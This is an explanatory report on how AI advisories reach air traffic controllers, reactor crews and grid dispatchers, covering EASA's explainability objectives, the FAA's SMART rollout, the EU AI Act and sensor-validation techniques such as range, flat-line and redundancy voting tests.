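# Explainability and input data validation for AI decision support in safety-critical operator roles

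## How an automated advisory reaches an operator

Decision support in safety-critical work is software that turns measurements of a hazardous process into advice for the operator, the person in control of that process. The operator may be an air traffic controller, a pilot, a reactor operator or a grid dispatcher. Operators act in real time and are responsible for the result. An advisory is a machine's recommendation that takes effect only if the operator acts on it, unlike automatic control, such as an autopilot holding a heading.

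For decades, engineers wrote the rules behind automated advisories by hand, and anyone who doubted an advisory could, at least in principle, look up its rule. Increasingly, advisories come from models trained on past data, and there is no written rule to look up. The operator still has to judge whether the data behind the advisory are right and whether the recommendation fits the situation before acting, often in a minute or less.

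### From the sensor to the radio call

In this example, two aircraft are converging at the same level, about 35,000 feet, each flying at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute). Aircraft A is heading north, 40 miles from the point where the tracks cross. Aircraft B is heading west, 42 miles from that point. If nobody intervenes, they will pass about 1.4 miles apart in about five minutes. Controllers handling cruising traffic by radar must commonly keep aircraft at the same level at least 5 miles apart. The decision-support system advises turning A 15 degrees right, which takes it behind B with a gap of about 6.2 miles.

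An automated advisory starts with data from sensors and databases. Radar gives each aircraft's position, and many aircraft also broadcast a position from their own satellite receivers. The altitude usually comes from the aircraft's altimeter through its transponder, a radio that answers the radar's signal. So the statement that A and B are "at the same level" depends on two instruments that the controller cannot see. Databases supply the flight plans and the forecast winds.

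These data travel over networks to the control centre and can arrive late, out of order or not at all. Input validation software tests whether they are accurate, current and complete. It should reject, for instance, a position that implies a speed of 2,000 knots. The model then projects both tracks forward, finds the conflict and compares possible remedies. Its output becomes an advisory, a short instruction with a callsign and a heading, which the display shows to the controller, perhaps with a line along the proposed track.

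The controller checks for anything the advisory may have left out, such as a third aircraft or a storm to the east, and then accepts, changes or ignores it. The advisory affects the aircraft only if the controller radios an instruction to the pilot, who reads it back and turns. The next radar returns show whether the distance between the aircraft is increasing.

Plain geometry is enough to find this conflict. Machine learning is used where formulas are inadequate, e.g. to predict how fast a heavily loaded aircraft will climb, or which of several safe turns a controller would prefer. The usual tool is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its inputs are numbers such as positions, speeds and winds. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curve to the sum and passes the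 result to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, perhaps one score for each possible turn. To train the network, engineers run it on many past examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network may do well on cases that weren't in the training examples. Its "rule" for turning A right is then spread over all the weights, and no single line of code states it.

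Operators in other settings receive similar advisories but have very different amounts of time to consider them. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend when a collision may be well under a minute away. Its logic is hand-written, and pilots must normally follow it even against a controller's instruction, because they have so little time to weigh it. In a reactor control room, a fault-diagnosis program can compare pressures, temperatures and radiation readings with the patterns of known faults and name a likely one, such as a leaking steam generator tube. The crew then decides which procedure to open. A grid dispatcher may see a recommendation to lower one power station's output and raise another's because a transmission line would overload if its neighbour failed. The dispatcher may have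 several minutes to decide but cannot go and inspect the line.

### Four ways for the advice to be wrong

Suppose a fault in a data link has frozen A's position for 45 seconds. A is then 34 miles from the crossing point, but the model has received a figure of 40 miles. Without intervention, the two aircraft would have passed 5.7 miles apart. The advised turn, which was meant to take A safely behind B, instead brings them within about 1.4 miles of each other and so creates a conflict.

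This is false input, and an explanation offers little protection against it. The system could faithfully report that A and B were on course to pass 1.4 miles apart and that a right turn would increase the gap to 6.2 miles. Every step would be correct for the positions supplied. If the controller's screen uses the same frozen feed, it will match the explanation, and the controller will have no reason to doubt either. A data check, such as testing the time stamp or comparing the feed with a second radar, exposes the fault. An explanation that listed the age of each input would also help, but only because it would be reporting the result of a data check.

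Input can also be accurate and still unlike anything in the training data. Suppose B is a high-altitude drone flying at 70 knots and the network was trained only on airliners. The network will still score each turn, because it returns an output for any set of numbers in the right format. Explanation methods will also return reasons for the scores, and those reasons may look normal. A second radar does not help, because it only confirms a correct reading. Catching this problem takes a separate check that compares the input with the training data.

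A model can be faulty even when its input is correct and resembles the training data, because the network learned the wrong thing in training. For example, if controllers in the training records nearly always turned one airline's flights to the right because of where its main airport lay, the network may have learned to treat the airline's code as a reason to advise a right turn, and may give it more weight than B's position. Input checks will not find this fault because the input is correct. An explanation that scores each input by its contribution could reveal it by ranking the airline's code highest, but only if the explanation reports what actually produced the output and the controller has time to read it.

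The last kind of wrong advice is correct for the developers' goal but wrong for the controller's. Developers may have set the software to choose the safe turn that adds the fewest miles, while the controller may care more about keeping A out of the next sector to the east, where a colleague is already overloaded. No data check can detect this mismatch unless the colleague's workload was one of the inputs and was wrong. Stating the criterion plainly ("shortest added distance") would let the controller see the mismatch at once.

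Data checks and explanations therefore cover largely different failures. False or unfamiliar input requires a data check. An explanation could reveal a faulty model or a goal the operator does not share, though whether operators would then reject the advice needs to be tested experimentally. An operator who receives only explanations has no defence against the frozen radar track, and is arguably worse off than without them, because a coherent explanation makes the false picture more convincing.

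### EASA's levels of AI

How much of this judging the operator must do depends on what the system is allowed to do by itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into four levels by the relationship between the system and its human user. EASA (2026) described these levels, which come from its May 2023 AI Roadmap, in a conference paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The right-hand column of the table below applies them to the two converging aircraft.

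| Level | What the system does | The converging aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making | Software sorts last month's radar recordings for an archive |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | "Turn A 15 degrees right" appears on the screen and the controller decides |
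| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Makes automatic decisions or takes actions under human oversight | Software sends the turn to the cockpit by data link, and the controller can stop it |
| 3: advanced automation | May run operations with limited or no human intervention in real time | Software keeps the aircraft apart with no controller watching the pair |

The operator's duty to judge begins at Level 1 because the output first affects a decision there. At Level 0, an error in the archive may distort statistics, but no controller is about to act on it. At Level 1, an error can reach the aircraft, but only through the controller, who is the last barrier. At Level 2, the operator's duty is to supervise, which is arguably harder because the aircraft may already be turning before anyone questions the turn.

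Level 1 includes both software that only highlights A and B and software that recommends the turn. Even highlighting carries risk, because a controller who has come to rely on it may search less carefully for pairs that the software missed.

In its paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard, and that users may trust outputs too much or too little. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. For the AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, it proposes formal qualification, to a standard that matches the risk, when people rely on a tool's outputs in a safety-related activity without verifying them fully and independently. Tools whose outputs are verified in this way may not need it. EASA has also drafted explainability objectives for Levels 1 and 2.

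The word "independently" makes that test hard to meet. A controller who compares the advised turn with a screen fed by the same frozen radar track has verified very little.

### SMART in United States airspace

The largest current deployment of this kind in air traffic management is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that SMART looks for congestion before it develops, so that staff can consider changes to schedules and routes hours or even days ahead.

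SMART's advice therefore comes well before the 15-degree turn in the running example. It concerns flows of traffic and goes first to traffic managers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had earlier described something closer to the example. In his remarks, reported in AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, a controller is notified that slightly changing one flight path would remove a conflict an hour and a half or two hours before it happens. The current procedure has more steps. According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center forwards them to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to carry them out. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft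 apart.

By EASA's definitions this would be Level 1, since people make every decision. But the people in the chain do not all see the same information. The specialists in Washington work with the system's data. A facility manager receives a recommendation that two other offices have already passed, and may reasonably assume that somebody has checked it. The controller who handles the rerouted traffic may have had no part in the choice. With 200 streams feeding the forecast, nobody at the end of the chain can check the inputs by eye, so a stale wind or staffing feed would have to be caught much earlier.

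The developer, Air Space Intelligence, won a 12-year, $875 million contract in June 2026 for SMART and the data system beneath it. In the FAA announcement, its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, spoke of supporting controllers and of a safer, more predictable airspace. E&E News's *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* reports that Air Space Intelligence and Thales, two of the three firms involved at an earlier stage, said the tool would not replace controllers' second-by-second decisions. Air Space Intelligence also built Flyways, a tool for airline dispatchers. Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that Alaska Airlines credits Flyways with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. An Alaska manager stressed in the same report that Flyways suggests routes and does not decide them.

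Critics have mostly asked about evidence. On October 9, more than two dozen members of Congress called for a pause. In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they object that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and that, by several accounts, frontline staff had only days' notice of the launch, or none. They cite research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, particularly under heavy workload. Two of their central questions are how well SMART performs with degraded data and whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after their facility's leadership has accepted it.

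The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). Representative Don Beyer, a sceptic, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries, as Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

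On November 10, fifty days after the launch, the FAA went ahead and extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, although the lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first. The agency said that the tool had by then helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Those figures, which Ryan also reported, are evidence of efficiency on the flights that staff chose to reroute. Judging the human check would require other figures, namely how many recommendations staff turned down and how many turned out to be wrong.

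Three days later, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool has no direct feed into the system that controllers use. The lack of a direct feed addresses the concern that the software might corrupt controllers' equipment, but bad advice can still affect traffic through the people who accept it.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA on November 24 that they had yet to receive "any substantive information proving the system was properly validated" before SMART's nationwide rollout. Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that they asked which data the agency had used to validate SMART and what would keep traffic moving if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the rollout's pace, and asked for a reply by November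 30.

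## What operators need to be told, and what regulators require

Controllers, engineers and investigators need different information about the same software. A controller who reads "Turn A 15 degrees right" has a few seconds to decide whether to transmit it in the current traffic. The engineer who trained the network wants to know how it turns positions and speeds into scores, and whether it has picked up a bad habit, such as favouring one airline's code. A chart of the network's weights may help the engineer but would only delay the controller. If aircraft A and B come too close after all, an investigator needs a complete log, with times, of what data the software received, what it displayed and what the controller did. Nobody can read such a log while handling traffic.

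EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024, treats explainability for end users separately from the deeper insight that engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators need. Operational explainability means giving end users, such as pilots and controllers, understandable information on how the system reached its results. For development, EASA's stated aims are to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, find leftover bias and confirm that the model has no unintended behaviours.

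The paper also divides Level 1 in two. Software that only highlights A and B is Level 1A. EASA expects it not to change how people work, so the existing rules for displays suffice. Software that recommends the turn is Level 1B and needs explanations, because the operator has to use its output to decide. This division is convenient for developers but doesn't account for controllers who come to rely on the highlighting.

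### Five attributes, applied to one turn

To make operational explainability something a certifier can assess, EASA splits it into five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

Understandability means that the operator perceives the explanation correctly and can take it in during the task. "Right 15" fails because it could mean a turn of 15 degrees or a turn onto heading 015. These are the same for A, which is flying north, but B is flying west and would have to turn 105 degrees to reach heading 015.

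An explanation is relevant if its recipient can use it to assess whether the advised action is appropriate. The predicted gap of 6.2 miles is relevant because the controller can compare it with the required 5 miles. The network's score of 0.91 for this turn is not, because nothing on the radar screen corresponds to it.

EASA wants the level of abstraction, meaning the amount of detail in an explanation, to depend on the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and the user's general trust in the system. An experienced controller at a busy hour might get one line, while a trainee on a quiet night might open a list of the turns the software rejected. The designer can set the level in advance, the user can choose it, or the system can adapt it to the situation within fixed limits. EASA observes that a trusting user may accept less detail and a wary one may ask for more. The advice on trust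 is questionable because following it literally would give the least information to the controllers who are most likely to accept a bad turn.

Timeliness is the tightest constraint in the example. The aircraft are five minutes from the crossing point, but the advised turn works only if A makes it soon. In this geometry, each second of delay reduces the separation the turn produces, and after about 47 seconds a 15-degree turn no longer gives 5 miles. Reading, checking, the radio call and the turn itself all have to fit into that time. EASA asks developers to decide when each explanation should appear and to let users request more detail. It accepts that a real-time explanation may bring no benefit in a time-critical situation and can come afterwards. A later explanation can still help with a report or the next conflict.

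In its only sentence on validity, EASA states that the applicant, the company seeking approval, should ensure that the explanation is valid. It sketches a way to comply for each of the other four attributes, but not for validity. Yet an explanation can have the other four and still be false. Suppose the network advised the right turn because of the airline's code, but the display attributes the advice to B's position. The controller gets a clear, relevant, short and timely reason that had little to do with the output.

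### What an explanation may contain

EASA lists six things that an explanation might include, as a first set of criteria rather than a minimum. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of each.

| Content | For the advised turn |
|---|---|
| The goal of the action | "Keep 5 miles apart, add the fewest miles" |
| The assumptions and context of the training | "Trained on airliners only" |
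| The usual way of reasoning: the logic, or the steps and the weight of each factor | "A reaches the crossing 15 seconds before B. A right turn takes it behind B" |
| The elements of the situation that the system selected and analysed | "Considered: B and one aircraft climbing from below" |
| Strategic trade-offs, for instance between cost and risk | "Longer track preferred to a climb, to save fuel" |
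| The sources of the data | "Position of A: radar" |

Besides the goal, two of these lines could help an operator spot a wrong advisory. The training context would matter if B were the 70-knot drone, and the list of traffic considered would show whether the software had missed a third aircraft.

EASA includes sources because two pilots may be reading the weather from different ones and should know it. The last line, "Position of A: radar", would also need to give the reading's age, because it remains true even when the track is frozen.

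Some of this knowledge doesn't need to be on the screen. EASA uses the term latent explainability for what users learn in training about how a system works, which lets them work out the reason for an advisory themselves. A controller who knows that the software always looks for the shortest safe detour doesn't need to read that each time. This is attractive for urgent work because it takes no time during the conflict. However, the training covers only how the system normally behaves. Controllers can't learn from it that today's track of A is frozen, and a software update may make what they learned wrong without their noticing.

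### What controllers ask for

Researchers have seldom started by asking controllers whether they want explanations. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) did so in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, using video sessions of two to three and a half hours each with eight licensed controllers from four countries. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had found a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers then went through 11 goals a controller might have in that situation, such as checking safety, settling a disagreement with the software or writing a report, and asked whether each goal made an explanation necessary.

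All eight controllers wanted explanations when writing reports, and seven wanted them when justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted explanations to learn from the system, and six to understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently, though two controllers said such explanations mattered more after the operation than during it. Only half wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the advice. One said there was mostly no need for it after rejecting an advisory, while another thought explanations "could completely change" a decision.

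When the advice matched their own assessment, all eight controllers would accept it. Seven wanted no explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on demand. This is sensible in ordinary traffic and saves time, but it also lets a frozen track go unnoticed, because the controller and the software are relying on the same bad data.

The controllers also ranked the goals by importance. Ensuring safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5. The two goals for which nearly all of them wanted explanations, supervisors and reports, came last, with medians of 9.5 and 9.25. The differences in ranking weren't statistically significant (p = 0.098), but with only eight controllers, that is little evidence either way.

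Even when asked to imagine distrusting a new system, five of the eight controllers considered explanations unnecessary. One controller reasoned that a distrustful person would also be sceptical of the explanation. For live work, the controllers suggested simple aids, such as a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant traffic, with keywords instead of full sentences. They wanted fuller explanations later, during radar playback.

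These preferences concern hypothetical software. No participant received a wrong advisory, so the study cannot show whether the controllers would have caught one, with or without an explanation.

Project Bluebird, a partnership of the UK air navigation provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has gone further by showing controllers working software. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud as they watched two programs run a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and plans no further than its next instruction. Falcon plans for the whole sector. It looks for the most efficient path for an arriving aircraft, finds the traffic that constrains that path, then the traffic that constrains that traffic, and optimises all the plans together. Neither is described as a neural network.

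For any chosen aircraft, the display marked the "relevant aircraft", meaning the traffic that limits what the chosen aircraft can safely and efficiently do. The Falcon display also drew Falcon's plans as lines. Controllers could judge the marking at once, since working out which aircraft matter is part of their job. In one case Hawk marked an aircraft because a faster one was closing on it from behind. The controllers dismissed this because the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate the gap shrinks by a mile every five minutes. They had identified an overcautious rule without knowing anything about the code.

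The controllers could not always tell why Hawk acted as it did, even when they knew what it had considered. For example, they could not understand why it kept steering one flight that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's full plans gave them more information but were "a lot to interpret". Even a transparent and safe agent often lost their trust because it fell short of what they regarded as good controlling.

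Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary. They don't report how many controllers took part or how often the controllers' diagnoses were right. The result is still useful for choosing what to display, because a list of relevant aircraft is short and the controller can check it against the screen. In the running example, the list would show whether the software had taken the third aircraft into account, which is what the controller most urgently needs to know.

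### Competence and institutional trust

Some would say the attention to explanations is misplaced, because controllers already depend on colleagues whose reasoning they can't inspect. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how this works, based on observations in two UK operations rooms and interviews with controllers. Controllers use shortcuts and unspoken agreements with familiar colleagues. They are more formal and cautious with newly qualified ones, but still assume that training and validation have made the newcomers fit for the job. The paper calls this baseline assumption "institutional trust". It rests on real checks, since UK controllers qualify for a specific sector and must control for at least 14 hours a month to keep the qualification.

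A machine could earn its place in the same way, through hard testing in the sector where it will work, a record of good performance, and removal if its performance declines. Explanations would then matter mainly for training and investigation. EASA's paper gives this view some support, because it treats learning assurance, the evidence that a model performs as intended, as a precondition and calls explainability impractical without it. The Bluebird sessions also support it, since the agents lost trust because their controlling was not good enough.

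But the comparison with a colleague has limits. A human controller who handles ordinary conflicts well will probably notice that a 70-knot aircraft is odd, whereas a network with an excellent record on airliners may score the turns as usual. Institutional trust also requires an institution that has done the testing and can show it. The lawmakers who wrote to the FAA about SMART say they have not seen evidence of such testing.

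Controllers do not extend this trust to their tools in every case. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers learn the unusual cases in which a tool needs checking, compare one tool with another, and follow their training never to rely solely on tools for a decision. The researchers conclude that controllers will need to see what an agent is doing to work with it.

Proven competence should come first, because a good explanation of a poor model is of little use. But a test record describes performance across many cases, so the controller can't learn from it whether the current data are sound, whether the situation resembles those tested, or which aircraft the software took into account. These facts are much shorter than an account of the network's reasoning, and a display could give them within the 47 seconds.

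### EASA's objectives and their legal status

EASA's EXP objectives come close to calling for those facts. Under EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate its confidence in an output, based on measurements or a calculated uncertainty. Under EXP-05, it should monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), the specified range and distribution of conditions for which the developer has established its performance. EXP-06 and EXP-07 call for similar monitoring of the outputs and the confidence level.

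Other objectives cover how monitoring results are used. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act on it. Under EXP-18, their training and instructions should include procedures for handling the monitors' outputs, and under EXP-08 those outputs should be recorded. Under EXP-09, recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and should allow investigators to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs before an accident. The recording may have to include voice communications or images of the operator's workstation.

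With the slow drone, these objectives would work well together. The input monitor would flag B's speed, the display would show the warning, and the controller would know from training to set the advisory aside. But a monitor that compares inputs with the ODD would not flag the frozen track, because a position 40 miles from the crossing is ordinary.

None of the 19 EXP objectives sets a numerical threshold. They don't specify how often the input monitor may miss an unfamiliar case or raise a false alarm, or whether outputs with a stated confidence of 90% must be correct nine times in ten. They also don't require a figure for the share of wrong advisories that users reject, which is the figure that matters most to the controller's role as last barrier.

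The concept paper is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and can refer to it when dealing with an individual applicant. Two later documents bring it closer to law. On November 10, 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations. According to EASA's terms of reference for the work, the rules to be amended include those on air traffic services and controller licensing.

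The other document is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated June 3, 2026. It extends the guidance to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to Level 3 systems. EASA (2026) took comments on it until August 12. Both documents are still proposals.

For now, regulations serve pilots better than controllers. EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes require a flight deck that reduces crew errors and helps crews manage the ones they make. The 2024 EASA paper found no equivalent for air traffic management, where the European regulation covers matters such as fatigue and stress but doesn't require equipment designers to consider human factors.

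### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so the earlier date can apply to a grid dispatcher's software.

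Whether it does depends on its purpose. Under the amended text, for instance, AI used solely to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that only looks for the cheapest mix of power stations might therefore be exempt from the duties. Older software might also be exempt, because the duties apply to a system already in service only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030.

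The Act's duty to inform, set out on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for "deployers", the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, "where applicable", and give specifications for the input data, "when appropriate". Because this information goes to the organisation, a grid company could receive excellent documentation and little of it might appear on the dispatcher's screen.

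Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. It does not specify how to measure whether they manage to do so in the time available.

Article 26(4) requires deployers, to the extent that they control the input data, to ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose (European Commission, *Article 26*). This wording addresses the case of a company that feeds unsuitable records into a system. It fits a live process less well, because the usual problem there is a wrong, late or missing reading. For example, a frozen power-flow reading from the right line is relevant and arguably representative. If an outside supplier provides the feed, the deployer may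 not control it at all.

These requirements reach aviation indirectly. For high-risk AI in certain product sectors, including aviation, the Act applies only a few of its articles directly and leaves the rest to sector law. When the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take Section 2 of the Act's third chapter "into account". That section includes Articles 13 and 14, but the duty on input data is in Article 26, which falls in Section 3, so the aviation rules don't have to reflect it. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to Section 2.

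### Medicine and nuclear power

US federal law excludes some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from device regulation. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, one condition is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

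The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6 and replaced on January 29. The agency recommends that the software or its labelling state which inputs are required, how users obtain them and what quality they need, and summarise in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to the CITI Program, a training provider, the FDA also recommends that outputs point out missing or unusual inputs. This recommendation addresses data checks at the moment of use more directly than anything in Articles 13 or 26 of the AI Act, but unlike the condition in the statute, it is not binding.

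Under the FDA's guidance, software meant for time-critical decisions generally fails the condition, because clinicians have no time to review the basis for its advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". By the same reasoning, a controller with 47 seconds probably couldn't review the advised turn independently, however good the display. The FDA regulates such software as a device, so some of the scrutiny takes place before anyone uses it. When time is short, EASA's paper lets the explanation come later and relies on its other objectives for assurance. The FDA seems more candid about what a person can check in a hurry. But the statutory condition concerns what the software is meant to enable, so a program can meet it without anyone measuring how often clinicians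 catch bad advice.

Nuclear regulators have published broader principles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 AI strategic plan grades possible uses by how much of the decision the machine takes over, from offering insight to full autonomy. In September 2024 the commission and its Canadian and British counterparts issued a joint paper on what developers should consider. It says the care a system needs depends on how autonomous it is and on the consequences if it fails. Neither document is binding, and neither specifies what a reactor crew must be told about the readings behind a diagnosis such as a leaking steam generator tube.

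## Checking single readings and duplicate sensors

Before a display can warn a reactor crew or a controller about a bad reading, software has to detect it. The simplest way is to test each signal on its own as it arrives. Oceanographers have published clear versions of such tests because their instruments work unattended for long periods. The manual for water-level sensors from the US ocean-observing programme IOOS (2021) requires a test of physical range and strongly recommends tests for spikes and rate of change. The same tests suit an aircraft's position or a reactor's pressure, but with different limits and much less time to decide.

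### Tests on one signal

A range test rejects values that cannot be real, such as an airliner at 90,000 feet. It catches broken sensors and garbled messages but misses wrong values that are plausible, such as Aircraft A's frozen position. Tighter limits catch more faults but also reject real extremes, which are the readings the operator most needs in an emergency. Engineers can vary the limits with the circumstances, since an airspeed of 182 knots is normal on approach to landing but worrying at 35,000 feet.

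A rate test compares each value with the previous one and catches sudden jumps. It misses slow drift, and a maximum speed limit also misses the frozen track, whose speed is zero. The interval between the compared values matters as much as the limit. If each reported position can be off by 0.05 nautical miles, two reports a second apart with opposite errors could misstate A's speed by 360 knots, so a strict limit would reject good data. Over 12 seconds, the same errors would distort the speed by only 30 knots, but a false position could influence the advisory for up to 12 seconds.

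A flat-line test catches a frozen value by counting repeats. A moving aircraft's position changes between reports, so two or three identical positions would expose A's frozen track. Altitude is harder to check, because an aircraft cruising at 35,000 feet should report the same level for an hour. A low limit on repeats would raise constant false alarms, and a high one would let a stuck altimeter go unnoticed. ODWG, which publishes quality-control software for water sensors, uses limits of 5 and 10 repeats in a worked example with salinity readings. At one reading every 15 minutes, 10 repeats take two and a half hours, which is acceptable for an estuary but too long for an aircraft.

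The age of the timestamp is a more direct test of staleness. Position data can be only seconds old when it is sent. The US rules in the eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* require an aircraft in flight to transmit its position at least once a second and within 2 seconds of measuring it. An age limit of 5 seconds would have exposed the frozen track before A had flown a mile, while a limit of 2 seconds would reject data at every small network delay. The test fails if software along the way stamps each message with its time of arrival, because an old position then looks new. A wrong clock can also make good data look bad. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from CANSO, the association of air navigation providers, describes ground systems that cut off text messaging with aircraft because interference had shifted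 the aircraft's clocks.

Missing values are easy to detect only if they look different from valid readings. Many industrial sensors send 4 milliamps for the bottom of their scale and 20 for the top, so a cut wire, which gives 0, cannot be mistaken for a low reading. Software that fills gaps with zeros or the last good value makes missing data look like real readings. The threshold to set for missing values is how long to wait before treating the signal as lost. A radar that turns once every 12 seconds will sometimes miss an aircraft, and dropping the track after one miss would make aircraft blink on and off the screen. Some air traffic systems therefore move the symbol onward from its last known position. After three misses, the software has been estimating the position for 36 seconds, in which aircraft A flies 4.8 miles.

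Finally, many sensors send a status flag with each value. The flag can reveal internal faults that no outside test would find, such as a failed self-test. But it covers only faults the sensor was designed to detect, so a wrong value can still be flagged as good. If the flag has several grades, the receiving system also needs a cut-off, and a strict one discards usable data.

### Comparing two sensors, or three

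Airliners measure airspeed with pitot tubes, probes that face into the airflow and sense its pressure. Suppose A's three probes read 271, 274 and 182 knots. (The two higher readings are well below A's 480 knots over the ground because the air at 35,000 feet is thin.) With only the 271 and the 182, the software could detect that at least one probe was wrong but not which. The third reading makes it possible to choose, because 271 and 274 differ by only 3 knots, while 182 differs from them by 89 and 92.

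Middle-value selection is simpler still and needs no threshold. The software sorts the readings and passes on the middle one, 271, which is sound. An average would have given 242. If only one probe is wrong, the result stays between the two sound readings, however far off the third is.

Engineers must decide how large a disagreement should raise an alarm. Suppose each probe has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 knots and the software compares two probes once a second. If the errors are independent, an alarm limit of 5 knots produces about 280 false alarms an hour. A limit of 10 knots produces about three every two hours, and a limit of 15 knots about one every 2,400 hours. But with the 15-knot limit, a probe reading a steady 5 knots low would typically go unnoticed for over an hour.

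With a 10-knot limit, waiting for three exceedances in a row before raising an alarm almost eliminates random false alarms and delays detection of a large fault by only two seconds. The benefit is smaller in practice because real errors, such as those from turbulence, often last longer than a second.

If two of the probes ice over and the readings are 182, 185 and 274 knots, the vote selects the middle value, 185. That reading is false, and the one correct probe looks faulty. The differences between pairs are again 3, 89 and 92 knots, so no threshold on them can separate the two cases.

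Curtiss-Wright, a supplier of flight-control equipment, describes a voting scheme in which the majority shuts off the output of the device that disagrees. In the case of the iced probes, this scheme would disable the only sound one, which could stay off after the ice melts. If all three probes ice over and read 182, 184 and 185, the scheme detects no disagreement and raises no alarm.

### Common-cause failure

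In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent sensors wrong in the same way. Such failures reduce the benefit of redundancy. Suppose an aircraft has three probes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, two or more probes fail on about 3 flights in a million. If 1 failure in 20 has a cause that affects all three probes, that rises to about 53 flights in a million. Adding more probes of the same kind would barely reduce this rate.

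Ice can make duplicate sensors fail together because it affects every pitot tube on the aircraft at once. *Reliable Integration of Thermal Flow Sensors into Air Data Systems* (2018) calls freezing the main disadvantage of these probes and links it to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The remedy is a source that fails differently, such as a sensor that works on another principle or, as Military Aerospace's *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* describes, an estimate calculated from other measurements.

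A shared cause of failure can be much harder to see than ice. In August 2024, at a control centre near a conflict zone, every aircraft on one sector's screen jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two disappeared. According to CANSO, engineers found that the disturbance had reached three of the five radars through their clocks, which took the time from navigation satellites. The radars were in different places and measured positions independently, but they shared a source of time. A majority vote could therefore have rejected the two healthy radars. The engineers disconnected the radars' satellite antennas and used internal clocks, which they set against another time reference on the ground.

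### Three Mile Island and the wrong question

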